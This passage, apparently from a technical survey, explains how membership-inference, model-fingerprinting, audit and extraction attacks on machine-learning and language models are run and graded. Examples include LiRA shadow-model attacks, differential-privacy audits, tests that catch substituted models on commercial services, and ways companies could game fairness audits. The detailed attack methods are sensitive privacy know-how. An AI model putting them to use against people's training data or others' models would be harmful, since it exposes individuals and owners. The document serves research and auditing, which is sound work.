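Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, extend the objection to membership attacks in general. They call an attack a real threat only if it works on accurate models that don't overfit, needs only reasonable resources, and is right about at least 95% of the people it names as members when only one candidate in ten is a member. The data must also allow an unequivocal disclosure. They found that the influential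 attacks they reviewed were weak threats under these conditions.

Their 95% requirement means that the true-positive rate must be at least 171 times the false-positive rate. An ε of 5, with δ = 0, rules this out, because e^5 is about 148. By the advantage bound, the same guarantee looks almost worthless, since it allows an advantage of 0.99. This helps explain why a large ε can still be useful against attackers who begin with little suspicion. But a neighbour who saw the patient enter the clinic may start at even odds, and then 95% certainty takes a ratio of only 19, which an ε of 3 would allow. Requiring an unequivocal disclosure also seems too strict, since an insurer could act on a strong suspicion.

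*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) objects that membership experiments only detect who was randomly selected from a population. If everyone in that population has lung cancer, learning that a person was selected reveals nothing new about their health. That is true for an attacker who already knew the person had cancer, but one who didn't would learn it. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains why the experiments draw members and non-members from the same population. A model can reveal facts about lung cancer patients in general whether or not a given patient took part. Comparing members with similar non-members isolates the extra information revealed by including the patient's own record, which the patient can avoid by refusing to take part.

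The main argument for keeping the worst-case game is that nobody can reliably say what an attacker knows. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple cases, where the release is an estimated average, a successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the training set contained. An attacker with that much data could succeed where standard tests, which give the attacker less, find no leak. Guépin and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they let an attack use the rest of the training set, which raised its mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* warns against relaxing the definition by assuming that the data come from some known distribution, although statisticians often make such assumptions.

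Attackers can also learn more after a release. Suppose the hospital publishes its exact count of 100 patients and later publishes a count for the 99 patients other than the target. An attacker who subtracts the second count from the first has an advantage of 0.5 on the original count, up from 0.04. If the hospital had added Laplace noise of scale 1 to the original count, that advantage could not have exceeded 0.39, whatever anyone later published about the other 99 patients.

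## Estimating the grade from experiments

The hospital's count was simple enough to calculate every rate exactly. Nobody can do this for a large trained model, because the distribution of its answers with and without a given record is unknown. The rates have to come from an experiment:

1. The experimenter trains many models, some with the record in the training set and some without it.
2. The attack gives each model a score, which should be higher if the model trained on the record.
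3. The experimenter sets a threshold, and the attack says "in" whenever the score is above it.
4. The share of models with the record that score above the threshold is an estimate of the true-positive rate. The same share among models without the record estimates the false-positive rate.

To grade an attack on one released model, the experimenter instead keeps the model fixed and tests many members and non-members on it.

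### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

The attacker also needs to train models, in order to know what answers to expect. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested their shadow-model attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's.

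The classifier in this attack judges all records with the same outcome by the same standard, although some records are easier to predict than others. A model may be very confident that a healthy 30-year-old won't return to hospital, whether or not that patient was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore worked out a separate standard for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, has four steps:

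1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the target's record. Most of the experiments used 256 models.
2. The attacker asks each shadow model how confident it is in the record's true outcome, and converts the answer to log-odds. On this scale the answers roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker calculates the mean and variance of the answers from the models with the record, and does the same for the models without it.
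4. The attacker queries the real model. The score is the likelihood of its answer under the first distribution divided by the likelihood under the second.

This is the optimal rule from the cryptographic game, with estimates in place of the true distributions. Suppose that for one patient the log-odds average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model returns 4.5, that answer is about 20 times (e³) as likely with the record as without it.

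One set of shadow models works for many records, as long as each record is in half of the training sets. An attacker who learns of a new target record later would have to train new models, so Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record. This version measures how unusual the real model's answer would be for a non-member.

Most later methods try to reduce the computation needed. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* introduced RMIA, which reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.872 on a standard image dataset with a single reference model, compared with 0.69 for LiRA. But Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that the newer methods don't outperform LiRA with more than 128 shadow models. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability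 without Retraining* (2026) gives model owners a way to find vulnerable records without training any shadow models, by estimating how much the model's error on a record would change if that record were left out of training.

### Four measures of the same attack

Moving the threshold changes both rates. For the patient above, an attacker who says "in" whenever the log-odds exceed 3 has a true-positive rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%, which gives an advantage of 0.68, the highest possible. Raising the threshold to 5.09 cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the true-positive rate to 14%. The ROC curve plots the two rates against each other for every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, is 0.92 here.

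Researchers used to report mainly accuracy or AUC. Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is a serious breach even if it fails on everyone else. They compared attacks on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. The advantage in the table is twice the accuracy minus one.

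| Attack | Accuracy | Advantage | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues: one threshold on the model's error | 59.4% | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues: classifier from shadow models | 59.6% | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues: outliers only | 53.5% | 0.07 | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 0.28 | 8.4% |

The simple error threshold can't confidently identify any members, even though it is more accurate than the attack by Long and colleagues, which looks almost harmless if judged by accuracy. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, which the threshold ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Its accuracy comes from ruling pictures out, since all of the 1% with the highest error were non-members. Long and colleagues' attack gives confident results only for unusual pictures, and it identifies about one member in 45 at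 the strict threshold.

The AUC can mislead in the same way because it gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including those above 50%. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, a single threshold for all pictures had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold's true-positive rate was also about 0.1%, no better than chance, while offline LiRA's was 3.3%.

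The low-false-positive measure is also incomplete, because it ignores how well an attacker can rule people out. Ruling someone out usually does little harm, but it would be the damaging inference if the training set were a register of vaccinated staff. Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a single measure.

### How many accusations are right

Even a very low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1% are members, with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker correctly accuses 100 of the 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about half of the accusations are wrong.

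Jebreel and Sánchez measured almost exactly this case. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had a true-positive rate of 10.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.101%. If 1% of the candidates were members, 51% of those it flagged as members would be correctly identified. They then trained one version of the models with standard techniques against overfitting, and another that also started from a network pretrained on a large image collection.

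| Training | True-positive rate | Accusations right if 1% are members | If 10% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 10.2% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Less overfitting | 2.8% | 22% | 73% | 95% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained network | 0.6% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

As training became more careful, accuracy on new pictures rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%. The original models were accurate, but their average loss (a measure of error that takes confidence into account) was 71 times as high on new pictures as on training pictures. With less overfitting, the ratio fell below 2. A model's owner can calculate this ratio without running an attack, and across 41 configurations a higher ratio was associated with greater vulnerability. The experiment didn't cover the pictures used for pretraining, whose membership might still be detectable.

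The grade should not include the share of members, because that share isn't a property of the attack. However, anyone who uses the result as evidence about a particular person still needs to know that share.

### What a limited number of trials can prove

Low false-positive rates are hard to measure. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 non-members and gets no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The experiment therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If 1% of candidates are members and the true-positive rate is 10%, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would make about three out of four accusations wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish that rate from zero.

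As a rule of thumb, if an attack raises no false alarms in n independent trials, its false-alarm rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, and supporting the 0.001% that many papers report takes about 300,000. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each model had only about 25,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of a false alarm per model.

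The experimenter also has to fix the threshold before looking at the results. When Jebreel and Sánchez chose thresholds from the target model's own scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, they got no false positives, so every accusation was right. A real attacker doesn't know who the members are, so has to set the threshold using shadow models. Against the models with less overfitting, the false-positive rate then averaged 0.033%, more than 30 times the intended rate, and varied widely from model to model. When members made up 1% of the candidates, only 67% of accusations were right on average.

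The problem is worse for a single patient. With 256 shadow models, only 128 lack the patient's record, and even if none of them produces a false positive, experimenters can conclude only that the false-positive rate is below 2.3%. They therefore usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that the false-positive rate can then differ from record to record, even if the pooled rate is exactly 0.1%. They propose rescaling each score by how rare it would be for a model without that record. The result is still an average over records, and they cite an earlier experiment in which the attack had an average true-positive rate of 4% but identified one record 99.9% of the time.

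Jälkö and colleagues also found that the usual way of choosing training sets introduces a bias. If each shadow model trains on a random half of the same fixed pool, the training sets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. Sampling theory suggests that the variance is about half what it should be. For the patient whose log-odds average 4 or 2, halving both variances would raise the estimated AUC from 0.92 to 0.98. Scaling the variance back up corrects this but can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from random choices in training and doesn't depend on the pool.

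Different training runs can also expose different records. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At the strictest threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures at least once but only 367 in all 12 repetitions. The ranking of pictures from most to least vulnerable was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. A hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients should therefore select them by rank, with a generous margin.

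### Auditing a claimed epsilon

Experiments can also test a claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the inequality in its definition gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the hospital says its noisy count has ε = 1 and δ = 0, but a programming error has halved the noise, so ε is really 2. An auditor picks two datasets that differ only in the target's bit and runs the program 1,000 times on each. The auditor decides in advance to say "in" when the published number is at least the true count with the target's bit set to 1.

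1. The rule says "in" in 500 of the runs where the bit is 1 and in 68 of the runs where it is 0, which are the numbers one would expect. The simple estimate of ε is ln(500/68), or 2.0.
2. Both counts are subject to chance. With 97.5% confidence each, the true-positive rate is at least 46.9% and the false-positive rate is at most 8.5%. By the union bound, both statements hold together with at least 95% confidence.
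3. The lower bound is ln(0.469/0.085), or about 1.7. The claim that ε is 1 is therefore false.

If the program had worked correctly, the expected counts would have been 500 and 184. These would have given a bound of about 0.8, which is consistent with the claim.

The number of runs limits how high a lower bound an audit can find. Even if the hospital published the target's bit and the auditor guessed right all 2,000 times, the lower bound would be only 5.6. A low result can therefore mean that the program leaks little, that the attack was poor or that there were too few runs.

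Running a count 2,000 times takes almost no time, but training a large model that many times is rarely practical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* describes how researchers have cut the number of runs from millions to one. In a single-run audit, the auditor creates many special records, called canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and then guesses which ones went in. For simple programs, an audit can use little compute and still come close to the true ε. For the standard method of training neural networks privately, low-compute audits of the unmodified program still give bounds well below the theoretical ε, so they can miss errors.

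The *Guide* goes too far in saying that a failed attempt to refute a guarantee can assure users, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds, since another attack or pair of datasets might have refuted it. Canaries have a similar limitation because, as Jälkö and colleagues point out, real records may be more or less vulnerable than canaries.

### Measured results for language models

Hayes and colleagues trained their own language models, so they knew which texts each one had seen. In each experiment, they trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models. Models trained for one pass over the recommended amount of data had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. A model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, and the largest model, with about a billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.553.

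Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through the data, but 0.74 after two passes through half as much data. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest against a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members, or about 2.5 for every non-member. Half of the texts in the pool were members. If only 1% had been, about 2.4% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

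Earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less computation, on language models that other people had trained. The researchers couldn't choose the training data, so they often counted texts from before the end of the model's training data as members and later texts as non-members. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) summarise the problem with this split in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. Meeus and colleagues showed that a simple classifier that uses only the words in a text, and never queries the model, can separate the two groups almost perfectly. A text about the 2024 Olympics, for example, can't have been in a training set from 2022. When Duan and colleagues instead took members and non-members from the training and test parts of the same collection, most attacks did little better than chance.

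The standard membership game draws members and non-members from the same population, so that an attacker can tell them apart only by using the model. Critics objected that Duan and colleagues had deliberately made the two groups as similar as possible, but that similarity is part of the standard game. A simple check is to run a distinguisher on the same texts without letting it query the model. If it does as well as the attack, the experiment provides no evidence that the model leaks anything.

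Problems with test conditions also affect research on image and tabular classifiers. In a March 2026 critical review, Jebreel and colleagues examined 61 attack-dataset combinations from 13 influential papers. They could measure overfitting in 37 of them, and in 27 of those the model was more than ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met their requirement that 95% of accusations be correct, and no attack met all their conditions.

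Their standard is too lenient about reliability, because it counts an attack with no observed false alarms as reliable whatever the share of members. One attack that passed had correctly identified a single member. Their standard also seems too strict about computation. It rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours. The computation would be trivial for a small hospital model but prohibitive for a large language model.

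Attacks can work much better on models that receive further training on a small, specialised dataset. Lu, Patterson and colleagues studied a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, in *Leaky Students* (September 2026). The student writes its own answers to a question. The teacher also receives a reference answer and supplies probabilities for each next word, which the student learns to match. A hospital might use this method to keep confidential notes out of the student's training, since only the teacher receives them.

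The experiments covered 15 student models in mathematics, medical questions and programming, with 512 members and 512 non-members for each. The attack has the student write eight new answers for each record, then looks for words to which the student gives a higher probability than any of eight reference models trained without the record does. In one mathematics experiment only 7% of words met this condition, so averaging over all the words hides the signal. The mean AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. Existing attacks reached 0.826 when they also used new answers, so much of the improvement came from the new answers.

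At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 21% and 74% of members, depending on the student. With 512 non-members, this rate corresponds to five false alarms, so the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The experiment is too small to measure performance at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker needs the teacher, the original student, similar training data and the probability of each word. A version of the attack that uses only text had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

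Lu and colleagues also trained one of the students in each subject with differential privacy, at an ε of about 8. Although this guarantee allows an advantage of more than 0.99, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than chance. The student also learned less. On medical questions, ordinary training raised its score by 4 percentage points, and private training by 0.04.

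## Grading an identity test or an audit: which model is answering?

In an identity test, the two worlds are two models instead of two training sets. A hospital that rents a language model may want to know whether the provider is running the advertised model or a cheaper one. A firm may want to know whether a competitor is running a copy of the firm's model. These are the smallest attacks on a model, because the tester has to tell two models apart but doesn't have to build one.

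If the tester knows both models, and each always gives the same answer to the same query, one query that the two answer differently is enough for an advantage of 1. In practice the tester often knows only one of the two, and language models choose their words partly at random.

### The three parts of a fingerprint

A fingerprint is a set of answers that is characteristic of one model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, break fingerprinting methods into three parts:

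1. Queries: the tester picks inputs, such as random ones, ones that the known model gets wrong, or ones altered to lie close to the border between two answers.
2. Representation: the tester puts the answers in a form that allows comparison. This can be the raw answers or a record of which inputs get similar answers.
3. Detection: the tester measures how close the two representations are and calls the suspect a copy if they are close enough. Setting the threshold takes a collection of unrelated models, which show how similar two models can be by coincidence.

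Godinot and colleagues found that querying only inputs the known model gets wrong did about as well as the complicated queries used in many published methods. This works because good models mostly agree when they are right but make different mistakes.

Suppose the hospital's model and an unrelated model are each right about 90% of patients and disagree about 15%, so a random patient separates them 15% of the time. When they disagree about a patient the hospital's model gets right, the unrelated model must be wrong, which happens for at most 10% of patients. The other disagreements, at least 5% of patients, must fall among the 10% the hospital's model gets wrong, so a random patient from that group separates the models at least half the time. Five random patients from that group give an advantage of at least 0.97 in telling an exact copy from the unrelated model, compared with 0.56 for five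 random patients overall.

Godinot and colleagues tested the methods on image classifiers, with 100 queries and a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of copies that each of four methods detected.

| How the copy was made | Random inputs | IPGuard (inputs near a border) | SAC (similarity between answers) | Known mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
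| Copy with some weights removed | 71% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| New model trained on the original's probabilities | 46% | 64% | 81% | 78% |
| New model trained on the original's labels | 7% | 12% | 59% | 46% |

Subtracting the 5% gives the advantage, which ranges from 0.02 to 0.54 in the last row. A thief who takes the weights is therefore easy to catch, while one who trains a new model on the original's labels often goes undetected. More queries wouldn't help much, since most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100.

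A fingerprint has to separate the owner's model from every unrelated model, but not unrelated models from each other. That puts it between weak distinguishability, which requires separating only one pair of models, and strong distinguishability, which requires separating every pair that is far enough apart.

### When the answers are random

*TRAP* (2024) describes a distinguishing input for a language model. The tester asks for a number between 0 and 1,000 and adds a string of apparently meaningless characters, chosen so that one model answers 314 while others give arbitrary numbers. Finding such a string requires access to the known model's parameters, according to the comparison of identity tests in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026). Another test, REEF, also requires access to the suspect model's hidden layers, so it ranks lower than a test that succeeds with text alone.

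A single answer to an ordinary question rarely separates two language models. Suppose that when asked to name a smell, model A answers "petrichor" 60% of the time and model B 20% of the time. Either model can give any answer the tester sees, so one answer gives an advantage of only 0.4. But the tester can repeat the question and count how often "petrichor" comes up. Ten answers raise the advantage to 0.82, and 25 raise it to 0.97. The answers are independent because both models are fixed and the service makes a fresh random choice each time. As in the formula by You, a gap half as wide would take roughly four times as many answers.

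Some services let users turn the randomness off, so that the model always returns its most likely word. This can hide the difference between two models. If A returned "petrichor" 90% of the time and B 60%, both would now always return "petrichor".

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare random samples of text:

1. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. In the main experiments, the models had to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
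2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. The tester adds the average count within the first sample to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average between the samples. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
4. To see how large the result could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it. The service fails if the real result is among the largest 5%.

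The researchers altered five open models, either by storing their weights less precisely so that they need fewer resources to run, or by adding a hidden watermark to their text. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, an advantage of about 0.72. It was much worse at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when one model replaced another, except within Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

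They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. One company's version of a small Llama model gave answers about as different from those of Meta's weights as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) trains simple classifiers on a model's responses to follow-up questions. These classifiers could often tell larger and smaller models apart almost perfectly.

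### Picking one model from a list

The tester may have a list of candidates instead of a single suspicion. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies language models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain". Each candidate has a profile that records how often it gave each answer. For every new answer, a candidate receives

log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

where n is how often the candidate gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of answers it has on record for the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers that all the candidates gave. The candidate with the highest total wins. If N is 6 and V is 10, a candidate that said "petrichor" five times gets log(5.1/7), and one that never said it gets log(0.1/7). One "petrichor" therefore makes the first candidate 51 times as likely relative to the second. The 0.1 keeps a single unexpected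 answer from ruling a candidate out.

With 94 candidates, guessing at random would be right 1.1% of the time. Parikh's method was right 54.5% of the time with ten questions, 78.2% with twenty, 92.5% with forty and 98.4% with all 96.

These figures are averages over the candidates, so they don't establish strong distinguishability. If two of the 94 models always behaved identically, a method could reach 98.9% average accuracy by identifying the other 92 perfectly and guessing between those two, but its advantage on that pair would be 0. To give a strong grade, the grader needs the success rate for each model. If a method correctly identifies each of two models at least 92.5% of the time, its advantage on that pair is at least 0.85.

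Richardeau and colleagues try to separate models that are much more similar. Their 237 candidates are configurations of 25 models. Configurations of the same model differ in the instructions the provider has added (the system prompt), the precision of the weights, or the temperature, which controls randomness. The tester asks for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this, and at more than three-quarters of the steps, one word was at least twice as likely as the other. The patterns this produces depend on the configuration. A classifier looks for these patterns using 57 statistics, many from a standard suite of tests for random-number generators.

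The method identified the right configuration 60% of the time with 8 queries, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. It rarely got the underlying model wrong and mostly had difficulty telling apart system prompts or levels of precision. LLMmap, a method designed to recognise a stolen model despite such changes, reached at most 33%.

Both methods are much less informative about models that aren't on the list. Parikh's method always picks one of its candidates, so it assigns an unknown model to the nearest relative on the list. Richardeau and colleagues' method can label a sample "unseen". When they left 10% of the configurations off the list, it gave that label to 41% of the samples from the missing configurations, but only 23% of the samples it labeled "unseen" came from them. That works out to a false-positive rate of about 15% and an advantage of about 0.26.

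### Substituted models and silent changes

In October 2026 Parikh used the 96 questions to check services on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several providers offer the same open models. The whole check cost $7.20. Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to run.

The clearest mismatch was a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates for closeness. When asked, the service usually said it was Gemma 4. Models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently, but on three test messages the service charged for exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The service was gone from OpenRouter by 20 October.

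A service sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, probably because the provider had changed a setting rather than the model. Three other providers' versions of K2.5 also looked like K2 when Parikh turned off their reasoning mode. Two cases remain unresolved.

Parikh also ran an equality test on the same answers, comparing each service with other providers of the same model. This test flagged 22 services, including the four mismatches. The other 18 were closest to the right model but differed detectably from the other providers. Both results can be correct because the tests use different definitions of "the same model".

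The choice of definition matters most when a provider adds hidden instructions. Parikh cites an experiment in which the test by Gao and colleagues rejected honest services 67% of the time because of such instructions. The test correctly detected that the answers had changed, but these rejections are false positives for a tester who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model. Even if the test caught every swap, its advantage would be only 0.33. Parikh's method is less sensitive to hidden instructions. A one-line system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

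The tester also sees the bill, which can reveal hidden text. For the same one-line question, the bill listed 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. A normal bill doesn't prove there are no hidden instructions, though, since GPT-5 correctly gave the current date with no extra tokens on the bill.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that equality testing covers only the questions in the sample and can't certify that a service is faithful. A dishonest provider who recognises the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The tester would then get the genuine model's answers whether or not the provider was honest, so no number of those questions would help distinguish the two cases. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret,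 but hasn't tested this defence.

To detect a change over time, the tester can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. If run daily, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Raising an alarm only when a second, fresh sample also fails would reduce that to about one, but it would also lower the detection rate from 77% to about 60% for the typical alteration in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

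### When an audit becomes an extraction

An auditor often wants to know one property of a model, not which model it is. The Inria group's plan treats even this as a potential attack, and fairness audits provide most of the evidence. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a regulator who wants to know how much more often a model says "yes" to one group than to another. The regulator knows what kind of model it is and has plenty of data on the population, so they could calculate the gap if they had the model. Yan and Zhang compare two basic strategies.

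The regulator can query the model on random people from each group and compare the rates. Estimating the gap to within ε this way takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². The regulator can instead learn the model first, which makes the audit an extraction too. For some linear models with d features, this takes a number of queries proportional to only d × log(1/ε). With ten features and an error of one percentage point, the two expressions come to 10,000 and about 46, leaving out constant factors.

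Random sampling can also reveal the model, even when the regulator isn't trying to learn it. To estimate the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the regulator needs about 770 people from each group, or 1,540 answers. For the class of 1,001 threshold models, that many random queries strongly distinguish every pair at least 0.002 apart, at level 0.95, so the regulator could build a nearly perfect copy. A threshold model is easy to copy because it has only one number to find. The same 1,540 answers would reveal far less about a model that can treat every patient differently.

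### Flexible models and manipulated audits

That flexibility also helps a dishonest company. Yan and Zhang point out that a company could pass an audit and then switch to another model that agrees with every answer it gave the auditor. In their example, the auditor checks a random 400 of the 800 people in a group. This is enough to estimate the gap accurately, but a company that can use any pattern of answers can then change how it treats the other 400 and move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

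Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever of the remaining candidates the company switches to. In their method, the auditor assumes that each answer will be the least helpful one possible, and chooses the query that leaves the fewest queries still to make in that case. The auditor stops when the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining candidates differ by at most 2ε, and reports the midpoint as the estimate. They prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, though finding the best query takes too much computation for large classes.

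The auditor can stop while many candidate models remain, as long as they all have nearly the same gap. So a manipulation-proof audit has to determine the property being audited, but it doesn't have to identify the model.

Even that may be impossible if the class of models is very flexible. Le Merrer's *Antagonistic audits of AIs* summarises a 2024 study of this problem by Godinot and others, which measures flexibility by how well a class can fit random labels. If a class can fit any labels, some model in it will match whatever answers the company gave during the audit and treat everyone else differently. Le Merrer concludes that regulators need to add further constraints.

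One possible constraint is that the model treats similar people alike. Ajarra and Basu use this assumption against a company that falsifies some of its answers. Their auditor repeats each query with similar people and takes the most common response. In one experiment, when the company could falsify each answer with up to 40% probability, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method fails if the company falsifies most answers or if the model often gives similar people different answers.

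### How much of the model an audit reveals

Ajarra and Basu also propose a measure of what an audit gives away. If H is the number of models the auditor considered possible at the start, all equally likely, and V is the number still consistent with the answers, the identity leakage is

log₂(H / V)

bits. An audit that cuts 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks about 5.64 bits.

This measure counts candidates but does not include how much they differ. If the 20 remaining models were neighbouring threshold models, a copy from the middle of the range would be wrong on at most 1% of inputs. If they were scattered across the whole range, the copy could be wrong on about half of the inputs, although the leakage would be the same. A strong grade reflects this difference because it includes a distance.

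In their comparative questions, the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the difference between the two answers. With yes-or-no answers, the difference is 1, 0 or −1, and a 0 doesn't reveal whether both people got a "yes" or both got a "no".

For example, an auditor checks ten women and ten men, and all 2²⁰ patterns of answers are equally likely at the start. The auditor pairs each woman with a man, and the model gives both people in every pair the same answer.

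| What the auditor sees | Patterns still possible | Identity leakage |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 answers | 1 | 20 bits |
| Ten differences, all 0 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Only the overall gap, which is 0 | 184,756 | 2.5 bits |

All three audits show that the gap is zero, but the last leaks only an eighth as much information as the first. This advantage disappears if the model is as unfair as possible, outputting "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man, because then even the overall gap reveals all 20 answers.

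This is good evidence that an audit can reveal one property and little else. Even with unlimited comparisons, the auditor couldn't tell a model that flags every patient from one that flags nobody, since every comparison would give a difference of 0 for both. These two models disagree on every input, so an audit by comparisons can't strongly distinguish a class that contains both, at any distance. It can still weakly distinguish the class if some of the models treat the groups differently.

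In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, their auditor's error after 1,000 queries was generally well below that of random sampling or reconstruction, although reconstruction's error could fall almost to zero when it found the exact model. Their evidence on leakage is less convincing because the graph comparing their audit with reconstruction counts the individual answers revealed to the auditor. This favours comparisons, since a difference of 1 or −1 also gives away both answers.

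The protection also depends on the company's cooperation, since the company or a trusted intermediary has to calculate the differences. Most services answer one query at a time, so an attacker with an ordinary account could submit the same people's records separately and see every answer.

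## Grading an extraction attack: how close is the copy?

A membership attack or an identity test ends with a guess, but an extraction attack ends with a model. Grading it takes a second person, a judge, who tries to tell the copy from the original. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker queries the original and builds a copy.
2. A challenger flips a fair coin and puts either the original or the copy behind an interface.
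3. The judge, who has studied both models beforehand, examines the one behind the interface and guesses which it is.

The judge is now the distinguisher, so a good attack leaves the judge with a low advantage. Extraction papers usually report how similar the two models are without mentioning a judge, but each common similarity measure corresponds to one.

### Four goals and their judges

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) define four goals for an attacker, which the table lists from easiest to hardest. The judges in the last column are not from their paper.

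| Goal | What the copy must do | Judge it has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | be right as often as the original | one who sees only each model's total of right answers |
| Fidelity | give the original's answer on inputs from a stated distribution | one who samples ordinary inputs |
| Functional equivalence | give the original's answer on every input | one who chooses the inputs |
| Identical parameters | contain the same numbers | one who reads the parameters |

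A copy that fully achieves one goal also achieves those above it. The reverse isn't true, most clearly for task accuracy. Suppose the hospital's yes-or-no model is right about 90% of patients, and another firm, without ever querying it, trains its own model that is also right about 90%. The second model matches the original's task accuracy, but if the two make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 20% of patients.

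An attacker's goal depends on their motive. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a thief who wants a free model only needs accuracy, and benefits if the copy corrects some of the original's mistakes. Someone preparing a further attack wants the copy to reproduce those mistakes.

Papers also use the word "fidelity" differently. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean agreement on all inputs, which is functional equivalence in the table. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes it as agreement even on inputs designed to cause errors. It is therefore hard to interpret a fidelity figure without knowing which inputs it covers.

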